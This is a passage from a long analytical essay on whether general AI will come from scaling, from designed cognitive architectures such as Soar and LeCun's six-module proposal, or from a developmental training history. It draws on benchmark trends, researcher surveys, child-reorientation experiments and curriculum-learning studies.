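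Alexander adds that companies already have the computers to run a new approach at full size. This makes a long delay less likely, but it could also make the new system arrive more suddenly, as Steven Byrnes expects. Because Alexander allows for a new approach, his argument supports steady progress more than it supports scale alone.

### The record on two curves

Epoch AI, a research group, combines each model's scores on many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra give scores of 125.8 for GPT-4 (March 2023), 142.3 for o1 (December 2024), 150 for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 167 for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026). The best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before.

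If abilities had suddenly combined, one model should have scored far above this line, with many benchmarks rising together. At 15 points a year, a jump worth three years of progress would be 45 points, which is more than the entire gain from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra. The blogger TheZvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI), accepts that the public models alone could suggest a smaller step at Anthropic's Claude Mythos in 2026, but he sees a steeper slope once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. An apparent jump can therefore simply reflect which models a company releases. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the steeper slope, since October 2025, is 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

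METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports the length of software task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. That length rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5, or about six doublings in 29 months. A later correction lowered recent values by up to 20 percent. If abilities had suddenly combined, the length might have jumped from minutes to weeks in a single release, because long tasks require planning, coding and checking to work together.

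By 2026 the measure was too imprecise to rule out smaller jumps. Claude Opus 4.5 could manage tasks of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, could manage about twelve. But *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the newer model, which allows for anything from almost no progress to a thirteenfold jump. In May METR listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure higher values. Any sudden jump in the public record was therefore most likely to be found near the limit of what METR could measure.

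METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in its November update. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026), citing The Information, gives a horizon of about a working week for recent models such as GPT-6 Astra and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If these second-hand figures are right, the trend continued without an obvious break.

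AI performance on real work may be improving more slowly than performance on automatically graded tests. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such tests favour tidy tasks. He says that from June to October, the length of real tasks that models completed inside OpenAI at 80 percent reliability grew much more slowly than METR's trend would predict.

### What was being scaled

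Progress can be smooth even if scale didn't cause it. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the pretraining loss of the company's models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, TheZvi notes that it had hardly changed by GPT-5.2, almost three years after GPT-4, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from training done after pretraining. Epoch's index rose by 24 points from GPT-4 to GPT-5 alone. This is strong evidence against pretraining alone explaining the progress in those years, though the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the nearly unchanged loss is a measurement artefact.

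Since February 2026, the loss has fallen by 0.156 a year, about seven times the earlier rate, according to Cotra and Denain (2026) in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Raschka (2026) took the figures as confirmation of his title, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. The figures seem to contradict Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence. In *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he says that the age of scaling is giving way to an age of research, and that making models another hundred times larger would help but not transform them. Yet OpenAI attributes the faster fall mostly to a combination of long-term research and investment in computation, so Sutskever may be partly right.

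Evidence from Anthropic also suggests that progress depends on more than computation. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, by Chan and Huamani, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computation did not cause the company's acceleration. Infobae adds that METR guessed about 80 percent of the acceleration came from using AI in research. Improving a method with the help of AI still changes the method. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether these changes left the basic method intact, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

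In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei sees "a smooth, unyielding increase" in AI's cognitive capabilities. Lockwood quotes the phrase in his notes on the work and compares Amodei's use of "scaling laws" to the way people reinterpreted Moore's law so that it would still hold. If every improvement counts as scaling, no result could show that scale was insufficient.

### What a rising average can miss

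A single ability can improve suddenly even when average loss falls smoothly. OpenAI had tested its models on open mathematical problems for more than a year before it moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76, which began producing what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms to calculate loss, the typical probability assigned to the right token rose only from about 40 percent for GPT-4 to about 47 percent for this model. Pachocki says nobody could have known beforehand which capabilities would appear at which loss.

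The wake-up hypothesis, however, predicts that many abilities will improve together, and an average shows that kind of change well. The smooth index is therefore evidence against a large, immediate merger, but not against Thane Ruthenis's threshold, whose effects could be delayed.

The more serious problem is that a rising score measures breadth rather than integration. Fifty separate programs, each excellent at one benchmark, could match a single model's score on Epoch's index if a switch sent each question to the right program, even if correcting one program changed nothing in the others. METR's long tasks come closer to testing integration, because a mistake in the plan usually spoils the code based on it. But the models attempt these tasks inside a software harness, so their success may depend partly on integration that engineers supplied.

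## The case that integration needs a designed architecture

Some engineers have spent decades building integration by hand into cognitive architectures, which are fixed frameworks for a general agent that specify its memories, the format of their contents, and the procedures for choosing actions and learning. According to *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022), which compares two of the best-known architectures, learning fills the memories but can't change the modules or the connections between them. An agent therefore can't learn a connection that its designer left out.

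The argument for starting with the whole goes back to Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI. According to *Towards a Predictive Processing Implementation of the Common Model of Cognition* (2021), Newell argued that good experiments and piecemeal theories were not enough to understand the mind. One theory may explain how people remember facts and another how they plan, while neither explains how a remembered fact changes a plan. Newell's group at Carnegie Mellon University developed Soar, a single architecture meant to cover a wide range of tasks.

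### One problem in Soar

*NL2GenSym* (2025) illustrates Soar with the water jug problem, in which an agent must measure out water with unmarked jugs. For example, the agent might start with empty five-litre and three-litre jugs and need exactly one litre in the smaller one.

Soar's working memory describes the current situation in small pieces, such as "small jug, contents, zero". A long-term store called procedural memory holds if-then rules. On each cycle, every rule that matches working memory fires at once, but the rules only propose actions, compare them or carry them out. When both jugs are empty, there is nothing to pour, so the rules propose filling the large jug and filling the small one. A fixed procedure picks one of these actions, other rules update working memory, and the next cycle starts from the changed situation.

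If no rule prefers either jug, Soar reaches an impasse. It then opens a substate, a temporary problem whose goal is to settle the choice. There it runs the same cycle and can simulate moves without making them. Filling the small jug first leads to a solution in four moves: fill it, pour it into the large jug, fill it again, and top up the large jug, which has room for two litres, leaving one in the small jug. Filling the large jug first takes at least six. Soar returns the preference for the small jug to the main problem, and the agent continues.

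Soar also learns from the episode through a mechanism called chunking. *Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words with Situated Interactive Instruction* (2025) explains that chunking creates a new rule whose conditions are the facts that existed before the substate and were needed for the result. Here the rule would be roughly "with these jugs, both empty, and this goal, prefer the small one". The next time the problem comes up, the rule fires immediately and no impasse occurs. Soar can also place a cue in working memory to retrieve a fact from semantic memory or a snapshot of an earlier situation, perhaps the last time it measured water, from episodic memory.

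The Common Model of Cognition is a consensus description of what cognitive architectures like Soar share. *Mapping Neural Theories of Consciousness onto the Common Model of Cognition* (Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues, 2025) describes working memory as the hub for most interactions between modules, and puts one decision cycle in humans at about 50 milliseconds. Planning in the model happens over a long run of these cycles, without a separate planning module.

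The designers try to solve the problem of integration with a hub. If an agent hears on the radio that a bridge is closed and this enters working memory, rules for choosing routes, estimating arrival times and explaining delays can all match it on the next cycle, and none of them needs its own connection to the radio. But an agent with no rule linking closures to arrival times would keep the old arrival time, even with both facts in the same memory. Although the architecture lets facts constrain each other, integration depends mostly on the agent's knowledge.

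Brain scans of 200 people doing seven different tasks provide some evidence that human brains have a similar arrangement. The patterns of activity were consistent with the Common Model's modules and their interactions. However, an artificial system might manage with a different arrangement.

### A limited shared store

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988 as a theory of consciousness. As Rosenbloom and colleagues summarise it, many specialised processes run in parallel and compete to place information in a shared workspace, which broadcasts it to all the others. Baars compared the workspace to a theatre stage, with a spotlight picking out what becomes conscious. A later version based on the brain adds "ignition", a feedback process that drives the competition. Rosenbloom and colleagues identify the workspace with the Common Model's working memory.

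The theory also claims that specialised processes need a limited shared store to coordinate, and this claim doesn't depend on its account of consciousness. Part of the reason is that a shared store requires fewer links. If $n$ processes all send results directly to one another, they need $n(n-1)$ one-way links, whereas through a shared store they need $2n$. For 50 processes, that is 2,450 links against 100. Adding one more process requires 100 new links if the processes are connected directly and two if they use a shared store. The processes also need a common format, or they can't use what they find in the store.

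This explains why the store should be shared but not why it should be small. The argument for a limit is that it forces the system to choose which items matter. When only a few items fit, all the processes work on the same ones, so the driver's route and arrival time both take account of the bridge. With unlimited room, each process would have to find what mattered among thousands of items, and two processes might easily settle on different ones. The drawback of a limit is that the system can deal with only a few matters at a time.

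Even if coordination requires such a store, an engineer may not have to build it. Researchers have reported a workspace-like structure inside a trained language model whose developers did not design one.

### LeCun's six modules

Yann LeCun's proposal also has fixed parts, but nearly all of them are trained. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) observes that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while automated systems need vast numbers of trials and still drive less reliably. He attributes this to people already having a model of how the world works, so a new driver doesn't need to skid many times to learn that taking a bend too fast is dangerous.

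When a car with these modules drives around a snowy bend, the perception module uses the sensors to estimate the current state of the world, including the car's speed and the snow on the road. The configurator prepares the other modules for the task, so that perception extracts the condition of the road and ignores the trees. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, such as holding the speed and turning the wheel. The world model fills in what perception missed, perhaps ice under the snow, and predicts the states that would follow the actions, in this case a skid.

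The cost module turns each predicted state into a single number for how bad it is. One part, the intrinsic cost, is hard-wired, so training can't change it. The other part, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic costs by training on the states and their costs stored in short-term memory.

If $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t$ the action, $f$ the world model and $C$ the cost, the actor looks for the actions that minimise

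$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} C(s_t), \qquad \text{where } s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t).$$

All the modules are differentiable, so the system can calculate how a slight change in any action would change the total cost. It adjusts the plan to lower that cost, performs only the first action, and then plans again from the new state.

A language model may have learned a lot about skids from text, but the loop that runs it only predicts what text is likely to come next. In LeCun's loop, a world model takes a possible action as input and predicts its outcome, so the system can compare braking with not braking before doing either.

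The world model also predicts abstract representations of a scene rather than every detail. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives the example of a driver, who needs to anticipate other cars but not the position of every leaf beside the road. LeCun's Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA) converts two inputs, such as successive pieces of a video, into abstract representations and learns to predict the second representation from the first. Because giving every scene the same representation would make prediction trivially easy, training also rewards representations that preserve information about the scene. Developers could stack several of these predictors, with the upper ones predicting that a cook making crêpes will fetch flour and eggs, and the lower ones predicting the movements of the cook's hands.

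LeCun's argument for integration depends on a single world model. He suggests that people have one adjustable model, probably in the prefrontal cortex, rather than a separate one for every situation. What it learns in one task is then available in others, and people can reason by analogy by applying a model set up for one situation to another. The configurator would have to do much of the integrating by adjusting the world model for each task, but it is the vaguest part of the proposal. Meta AI listed how to build and train it among the questions still to settle.

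### What AMI Labs has shown

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence), which raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, warned in Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* that the company was starting with fundamental research and would not release a product in three months. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* noted that the company had neither a product nor a research result in its own name at that point.

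However, LeCun and some of the engineers who joined him had published VL-JEPA in December 2025. The 1.6-billion-parameter model reportedly understood images as well as the best 2-billion-parameter models, with 2.85 times fewer decoding operations. LeMagIT thought its efficiency was more notable than its performance. According to Transformer, an earlier Meta model, V-JEPA 2, had enabled a robot to follow commands to move objects it had not seen before. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Michael Rabbat, who leads the work on world models at AMI Labs, said the company was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss products.

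The two models give some support to predicting abstract representations, and the robot gives some to planning with them. Neither model is a complete six-module system, so it remains unclear whether a trained configurator could coordinate all the modules. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that in July LeCun still considered large language models a dead end.

### Symbols, new skills and generalisation

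Gary Marcus has argued since *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) that a mind needs symbolic rules with variables, which can apply to any value the variable takes. A system with the rule "to double a number, add it to itself" can double any number, whereas one that has learned from examples may fail on numbers unlike those examples. He also thinks a system needs explicit models it can update and consult. In 2025 he pointed to language models that could state the rules of chess but still made illegal moves, which he attributed to the lack of a proper model of the board.

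In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* (March 2026), Marcus cites Altman, the head of OpenAI, as support. Altman had said he would bet on finding a new architecture that improves on transformers as much as transformers improved on LSTMs, an earlier kind of network. The remark supports Marcus on the value of new architectures. It gives less support to his case for symbols, because it would fit equally well with another neural network that, like the transformer, has no built-in symbolic rules.

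François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, is more concerned with how much practice a system needs. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. If two programs reach the same score on an unfamiliar game, one after ten levels and the other after ten thousand, the first is more intelligent by this definition, though a test of skill would rate them equal. ARC puzzles therefore give only a few examples of a rule that changes one coloured grid into another.

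Since 2025 Chollet has been working at his company Ndea on a combined design that uses a neural network to guide a search for short programs that fit the examples. But in December 2024 he accepted that o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length, could adapt to new tasks in a way earlier GPT models could not. His argument therefore counts most clearly against the pretraining-only reading of "scale alone", and less clearly against readings that allow more kinds of training.

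Ilya Sutskever says that models generalise much worse than people. In his November 2025 interview, he described a model that fixes one bug in a program and introduces a second, then fixes the second and brings back the first. He compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for ten thousand hours and beats a student who practises for a hundred, although the second student will probably have the better career. The bug example is a failure of mutual constraint, since the first correction should have limited the second. But Sutskever has not proposed a set of modules. He calls for a return to research, mainly to find better ways to learn, so he opposes relying on scaling alone but does not clearly support designed integration.

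### What researchers believe about scaling

In the most widely cited survey on this question, by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), 76 percent of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. Of the 475 people surveyed, 67 percent worked mainly in academia and 19 percent in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Respondents chose which themes to answer questions on. About 55 percent (roughly 260 people) chose reasoning and 31 percent (roughly 150) chose embodied AI, so the 76 percent is probably a share of a similarly self-selected group, not all 475.

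The wording covers all current approaches but doesn't specify whether scaling them includes new kinds of training or outside software. Later reports described the result more narrowly. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, applies it to language models, and Brodsky writes in *Beyond big models* that most of the researchers thought deep learning alone was not enough. But a respondent could doubt that scaling current methods will suffice and still expect the missing method to be another form of deep learning.

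Survey respondents were also asked what minimum share of symbolic techniques is needed for human-level reasoning, and 61.8 percent of those who answered said half or more. Francesca Rossi, who led the panel, favours combining them with other techniques. In an example she gave Brodsky, a language model proposes an answer and a symbolic component checks whether it makes logical sense.

Scepticism about scale was common before the AAAI survey. In 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues found that only 17 percent of the language-processing researchers they surveyed agreed that scaled-up versions of existing techniques would solve practically any important problem in their field. The respondents had guessed that nearly half would agree. The AAAI answers are at least eighteen months old. Models have improved considerably since then, and some respondents may have changed their minds in either direction.

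### Learning a function instead of building it

The main reply to people who argue for a designed architecture is that engineers don't necessarily have to build each function a system needs. Training reinforces whatever lowers the error, so if keeping track of the world or comparing plans lowers it, a network may learn to do so with its existing components.

Paul Rosenbloom, one of Soar's principal developers, concedes much of this in *A Qualitative Comparative Evaluation of Cognitive and Generative Theories*. He thinks that language models can't learn during use or reflect on their own reasoning, as many cognitive architectures can. But he also writes that training makes a language model's few basic mechanisms work well together, at least for predicting the next word. Cognitive architectures, though built for integration, have trouble with interactions among their mechanisms, and nobody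 has given them enough knowledge to perform well across a broad range of tasks.

Experiments on learned world models give mixed results. In 2022, researchers trained a small GPT-style network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. The network formed an internal representation of the board and used it to play. In a later study, transformers learned to predict driving directions in New York almost perfectly, yet their internal map of the city contained nonsensical routes. Training can evidently produce a world model, but it can also produce a substitute that works on familiar cases. The argument for a designed architecture is stronger as a claim about reliability than as a claim about what a network could ever learn.

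World models don't require LeCun's design either. World Labs, founded by the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, built its latest one, Atlas, as a transformer. *Atlas* (2026) reports that the model's performance improves with more training computation, and the company expects this to continue. Atlas generates and reconstructs scenes, which is a narrower task than planning any action, but it shows that someone can share LeCun's goal and still rely on scale.

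The case for symbols faces a similar difficulty. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind researcher, compares a language model to a net that still has holes no matter how densely it is woven, and his company, Unreasonable Labs, combines such models with symbolic procedures. When asked for a strong, flexible and light 3D-printed sheet, the company's system suggested a layered lattice like a butterfly's wing. Transformer's reporter and editor gave the same problem to an ordinary language model, Claude Opus 4.8, which produced designs for something similar. The designs looked passable to them, though neither was an expert. Scientists had been publishing on such lattices for decades, so the example doesn't show whether the symbolic procedures contributed anything new.

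Training cannot replace designed architecture for some functions. A model can use its own text as a kind of working memory by writing down intermediate results and reading them back. But continual learning requires a place to store experience, either in parameters that keep changing or in a file outside the network. Since 2024, developers have supplied memory, reasoning and tools through a mixture of training and added software.

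### When a new part changes the whole

Even if only one part is missing, adding it may be a large job. In *Challenges for Artificial Cognitive Systems*, Gomila and Müller (2012) set out to list separate problems for the field, but concluded that such a list would be senseless because the problems were too interlinked. For instance, how a system stores knowledge affects how it can retrieve it, and therefore how flexibly it can act. They thought learning, storage, flexible use and the system's own goals needed an integrated approach.

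*CogRec* (2025) describes a hybrid in which a Soar agent that recommends products queries a language model whenever it reaches an impasse. Soar's chunking mechanism then turns the model's advice into a permanent rule. Soar gains knowledge that nobody has to write by hand, but chunking was meant to summarise Soar's own reasoning. If the language model gives bad advice, the agent may store the mistake and apply it without querying the model again. A safe version would need to check advice before learning from it and remove bad rules later, and both would affect how the rest of the agent learns.

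The same worry applies to a language model with continual learning. Developers now test a model whose parameters will stay fixed, and build the harness around its behavior. If the parameters changed with every day's work, earlier test results might no longer hold, and the harness might no longer suit the way the model behaves. Hassabis's estimate that one or two big ideas may be missing is therefore a poor guide to how much work remains.

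LeCun's design partly addresses this. Because its modules are differentiable, engineers could in principle change one and retrain the others to fit it, without redesigning each by hand. Much of the integration would then come from training.

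## The case that integration needs a history of development

If training can form many of the connections between a system's parts, the course of that training may matter as much as the parts themselves. On this view, a mind's unity depends partly on the order and manner in which its abilities developed. Two systems could have the same modules and knowledge, yet only one might be well integrated, because its later abilities had developed by using the earlier ones. Alan Turing proposed a related idea in 1950, when he suggested building a machine with a mind like a child's and then educating it, rather than imitating an adult mind directly.

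### The room with the blue wall

The best-known experiments on this question began in 1986, when Ken Cheng let rats find food in a rectangular box, disoriented them, and put them back to search. They searched the correct corner and the one diagonally opposite about equally often, even though the corners had different patterns and smells.

The diagonal error occurs because diagonally opposite corners of a rectangular room have the same shape. If someone facing one corner has a long wall on the left and a short wall on the right, they will have the same arrangement when facing the opposite corner. The shape of the room therefore narrows the search to two corners, and choosing between them takes another cue, such as the colour of a wall.

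Hermer and Spelke (1996), in *Modularity and development*, gave people the same task in a white fabric room of 4 by 6.25 feet with identical red panels in the corners. An experimenter hid a ring of keys behind one panel, and the subject turned round at least ten times with eyes closed before searching. Toddlers aged 18 to 24 months looked for a toy instead, and a parent covered their eyes and turned them before the search. Each group of 16 did the task once with four white walls and once with a bright blue cloth over one short wall. The table shows how many people chose each corner first in each room.

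| | Correct corner | Diagonal corner | Other corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Adults, all white** | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| **Adults, one blue wall** | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| **Toddlers, all white** | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| **Toddlers, one blue wall** | 6 | 7 | 3 |

The blue wall made no difference to the toddlers. Practice didn't help either, and by the third try ten of them went to the diagonal corner and only two to the correct one. Children this age can use colours to find things when they aren't disoriented. Another group played peekaboo with the blue cloth beforehand and still failed. Hermer and Spelke concluded that toddlers reorient with a mechanism that uses only the shape of a room. In the terms used here, the toddlers had two pieces of knowledge that should have constrained each other but didn't.

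*Sources of Flexibility in Human Cognition* (Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Katsnelson, 1999) reports that children could find an object directly behind a coloured wall at about four, but an object to the left or right of it only at about six. Many were then starting to use "left" and "right" to describe the room. Among five- to seven-year-olds, success correlated with using such phrases in a separate task, but not with age, nonverbal IQ or vocabulary size. Perhaps language joins the two kinds of information, since a phrase like "left of the blue wall" combines them.

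To test this, Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues had 16 students repeat recorded newspaper articles word by word while they searched. In the room with the blue wall, the students now behaved much like toddlers, dividing most of their searches between the correct corner and the one diagonally opposite. Another group clapped back a constantly changing rhythm and still favoured the correct corner, although clapping was at least as distracting as repeating speech on a separate visual test.

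Two further experiments tested whether people repeating speech failed to notice the wall. When the object was directly behind a wall, so that colour alone was enough to find it, eleven of twelve adults chose the right wall while repeating speech. When it was in a corner to one side of a wall, they remembered the side but chose the blue and white walls equally often, because they couldn't combine the side with the colour.

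### Larger rooms and other animals

If this account is right, toddlers should fail in any room, and so should animals without language. Neither prediction has held up well. Cheng and Newcombe's *Geometry, features, and orientation in vertebrate animals* describes an experiment in which toddlers searched the correct corner much more than the diagonal one in a room of 8 by 12 feet, four times the usual area. In a small room, four-year-olds chose the correct corner 35 percent of the time and the diagonal one 41 percent, while in a larger room the figures were 57 and 23 percent. Nardini (2008) also found that toddlers of 18 to 24 months used wall colours when the design no longer had a bias towards geometry.

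Room size should not matter if all that children lack is a phrase. In *Why size counts*, Jones, Learmonth and colleagues (2008) traced the effect of room size to restricted movement in a small room and to how near the coloured wall is to the child. They favour a model in which children weigh several cues and adjust the weights with experience.

Ratliff and Newcombe (2005) point out in *Human Spatial Reorientation using Dual Task Paradigms* that chickens, pigeons, fish and monkeys have all combined a room's shape with its landmarks. Defenders of the language account reply that animals in such experiments usually get extensive training. In another defence, Lee (2006) argues that disoriented children use one process to reorient themselves by the shape of the room and a separate one to associate landmarks with particular places. If so, a child or a fish could find the right corner without combining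 the two kinds of information. Lee and Spelke (2010) accept that the use of colours and objects varies with the species, the surroundings and the task. This makes the theory harder to refute, because success with a landmark no longer counts against it.

Ratliff and Newcombe also repeated the experiment with adults. Someone who used only the shape of the room would be right on about two searches in four. Their students averaged 2.68 correct searches while repeating speech and 3.32 without it, so repeating speech interfered but didn't reduce them to using shape alone. A second group, who got a clear explanation of the task and a practice trial, averaged 3.48 and 3.74, which is not a significant difference. A third group had to picture a block letter and classify its corners, answering only "yes" or "no", and their average fell from 3.56 to 2.06. Occupying people's spatial imagination therefore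 impaired their searches more than having them repeat speech.

Language is probably a useful way of combining the two facts, but not the only way. Cheng and Newcombe, who reject the language account, concede that the effect on adults of repeating speech still needs an explanation. In *Getting Our Bearings*, Newcombe, Duval and colleagues report wide agreement that people and animals reorient by geometry, but much less agreement about landmarks. The safest finding for the developmental view is that a mind can have two relevant abilities for years and combine them only in some conditions. If language does join separate kinds of knowledge, a language model has had language since the start of its training, whereas a toddler acquires it late.

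### How a skill becomes available to other skills

The developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith had a more general account of how knowledge spreads through a mind. In *Beyond Modularity* (1992), she argued that a child first learns a skill as a routine that runs from start to finish, and the child's other abilities can't use the knowledge in it. Then, often after the child has mastered the skill, the mind re-encodes that knowledge in a more explicit form, a process she called representational redescription. Other abilities may be able to use the new form before the child can put it into words.

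In one of her examples, children balance blocks on a narrow support, and some of the blocks have a hidden weight at one end. Children of four or five do this quite well by feel. At six or seven they often do worse, because they put every block at its midpoint and say the weighted ones can't be balanced. By eight or nine they succeed again, and now take the weight into account. The six- and seven-year-olds have extracted a rule from their routine ("things balance in the middle"), which is wrong for some blocks. But because it is a rule, they can apply it to new blocks, test it and eventually correct it.

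She also asked children to draw a man who doesn't exist. The younger ones mostly changed the shape or size of a part, or left something out near the end of the drawing. The older ones interrupted their drawing routine to add a second head, or gave the man parts of an animal. She took this to mean that the younger children couldn't yet interrupt the routine to change it. That interpretation may be too strong, since other researchers got some young children to draw a two-headed man by showing them an example first.

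The adults in the white room had this kind of locked-up skill. They used the room's shape to choose a corner, but when Hermer and Spelke asked twelve of them how they had decided, only one mentioned the shape unprompted, and many thought they had guessed. Language models can have the opposite problem. The chess-playing models that Gary Marcus described had explicit rules but no routine that used them, perhaps because they learned the rules and the moves from different text.

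Redescription names a change more than a mechanism, and Karmiloff-Smith did not say in detail what produces the change. But the idea does suggest why a history of development might matter. In children, the explicit rule develops from a routine that already works, so the two are connected from the start. A system that learned the rule and the routine separately would have to connect them afterwards.

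### Abilities that help one another grow

Han van der Maas and colleagues gave the developmental view some mathematics in 2006. In their mutualism model, abilities begin separately and each one helps the others to grow. A larger vocabulary makes it easier to follow an explanation of a puzzle, for example, and better reasoning makes it easier to work out an unfamiliar word from its context. The model borrows its equation from ecology, where it describes species that benefit from each other's presence:

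$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1-\frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + a_i\sum_{j \neq i}\frac{M_{ij}\,x_j x_i}{K_i}.$$

Here $x_i$ is the current level of ability $i$, $a_i$ is its growth rate, and $K_i$ is its capacity, the level it would reach alone. $M_{ij}$ is the coupling, or how much ability $j$ helps ability $i$. Without the last term, every ability would follow an S-shaped curve up to its own capacity.

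Take two abilities with a capacity of 1 each and a coupling of 0.5 in both directions. Growth stops when the right-hand side is zero, which gives

$$x_1 = 1 + 0.5\,x_2, \qquad x_2 = 1 + 0.5\,x_1.$$

The solution is $x_1 = x_2 = 2$, so each ability settles at 2 instead of 1, with half of its final level coming from the other. If a second child has a capacity of 1.2 for the first ability and is otherwise the same, the two abilities settle at about 2.27 and 2.13, so the advantage in one raises both. Across many children, this effect produces positive correlations between abilities, and so a general factor, without any single underlying ability.

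The model also has something to say about suddenness, although its authors designed it for people. Suppose there are $n$ identical abilities and every one helps every other with coupling $m$. If they start at the same level, the equation reduces to

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = a x\left(1-\frac{x}{K^*}\right), \qquad K^* = \frac{K}{1-(n-1)m}.$$

Slightly stronger connections between abilities can greatly raise the level they eventually reach. With 50 abilities of capacity 1, a coupling of 0.01 gives a final level of about 2, 0.015 gives 3.8, and 0.02 gives 50. But the growth rate $a$ is the same in all three cases, so the abilities follow the same kind of S-shaped curve, with a higher ceiling when the coupling is stronger. Mutual help of this sort could make a mind much more capable without its abilities suddenly combining into general intelligence.

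Longitudinal studies have given the model some support. In a study published in 2017, Rogier Kievit and colleagues tested 785 people aged 14 to 25 on vocabulary and on reasoning about patterns, twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who started out better at either skill improved more at the other. The mutualism model fitted these changes better than a model in which one general ability drove both. In 2019 Kievit, Hofman and Nation found the same two-way relationship in 227 children aged six to eight.

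These studies only observed people, so something else, such as a good school, could have produced part of the pattern. Training studies test the idea more directly, because improving one ability should eventually improve the abilities linked to it. But when Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme reviewed 87 publications on working-memory training in 2016, they found that people improved at tasks like those they had practised, with no convincing sign of wider benefits. The links may be weak, or a few weeks of training may be too short for them to have an effect.

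Even if the mutualism model fit the data perfectly, that would not show that abilities are integrated. In the model, abilities help one another grow, but they need not use each other's results.

### What would count as development in a model

Developers could give an AI model a developmental history in at least three ways. They can choose the order of its training data, let it learn by interacting, or start with a small network and enlarge it.

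The order of the main training stages clearly matters, because reinforcement learning needs successes to reinforce. A pretrained model that solves a problem once in ten attempts soon produces some, but an untrained network might not succeed once in a billion attempts. It is less clear whether order matters within pretraining, where developers usually shuffle the text.

In 1993 Jeffrey Elman reported that a small network could learn an artificial grammar with nested clauses only if it started with simple sentences, or with a short memory that lengthened during training. His result became a standard argument for starting small. In 1999 Douglas Rohde and David Plaut ran similar experiments and found that networks trained on the full language from the beginning learned it at least as well as those that started small.

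In recent experiments with language models, ordering the training text from easy to hard has had mostly modest effects. Many teams tried it in the first BabyLM Challenge, a 2023 competition to train models on no more text than a child might encounter, and most gained little. *Beyond Random Sampling* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reported more positive results. Models given text in this order learned faster in the early and middle stages of training, and using the order only as a warm-up before shuffled text produced lasting gains of up to 3.5 percent.

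Another 2025 paper, *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining* by Luo and colleagues, may explain some of the disappointing results. Developers normally shrink the adjustments they make to a model during training, so the last text changes it least. If they save the best text for the end, the model learns less from it. When Luo's team reduced the adjustments less and averaged several late versions of the model, putting the best text last improved benchmark scores by 1.64 percent over random order. This shows that order matters, but the effect has little to do with abilities building on one another.

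In 2026 Elgaar and Amiri compared training on data in random order with several other orders, including one based on the age at which children learn words. The models went through the same sequence of phases whatever the order, and the benefit of ordering the data carefully shrank as models got larger. This gives some reason to doubt that a childlike curriculum will matter more at the scale of commercial models.

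Interaction has shown larger gains on narrower tasks. In *Once Upon a Time* (2025), Mayer Martins and colleagues had a small model write stories, which a teacher model rated for readability, coherence and creativity. One million words of this training improved the small model's storytelling as much as 410 million words of ordinary next-word prediction. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of interaction because the teacher had already learned from a great deal of text, although a human child's teachers have too.

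The most interesting results for the developmental view come from networks that are grown during training. Saunshi and colleagues at Google (2024) began with a shallow transformer and repeatedly added copies of its middle layers until it reached full depth. The grown models did better on reasoning problems than models that had been full-sized throughout, even when both predicted text about equally well. In late 2025, Kapl and colleagues found that the later layers of models grown this way contributed more than the later layers of ordinary models. Both kinds of model end up with the same architecture, so the difference in organisation comes from their history.

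### Different routes to the same organisation

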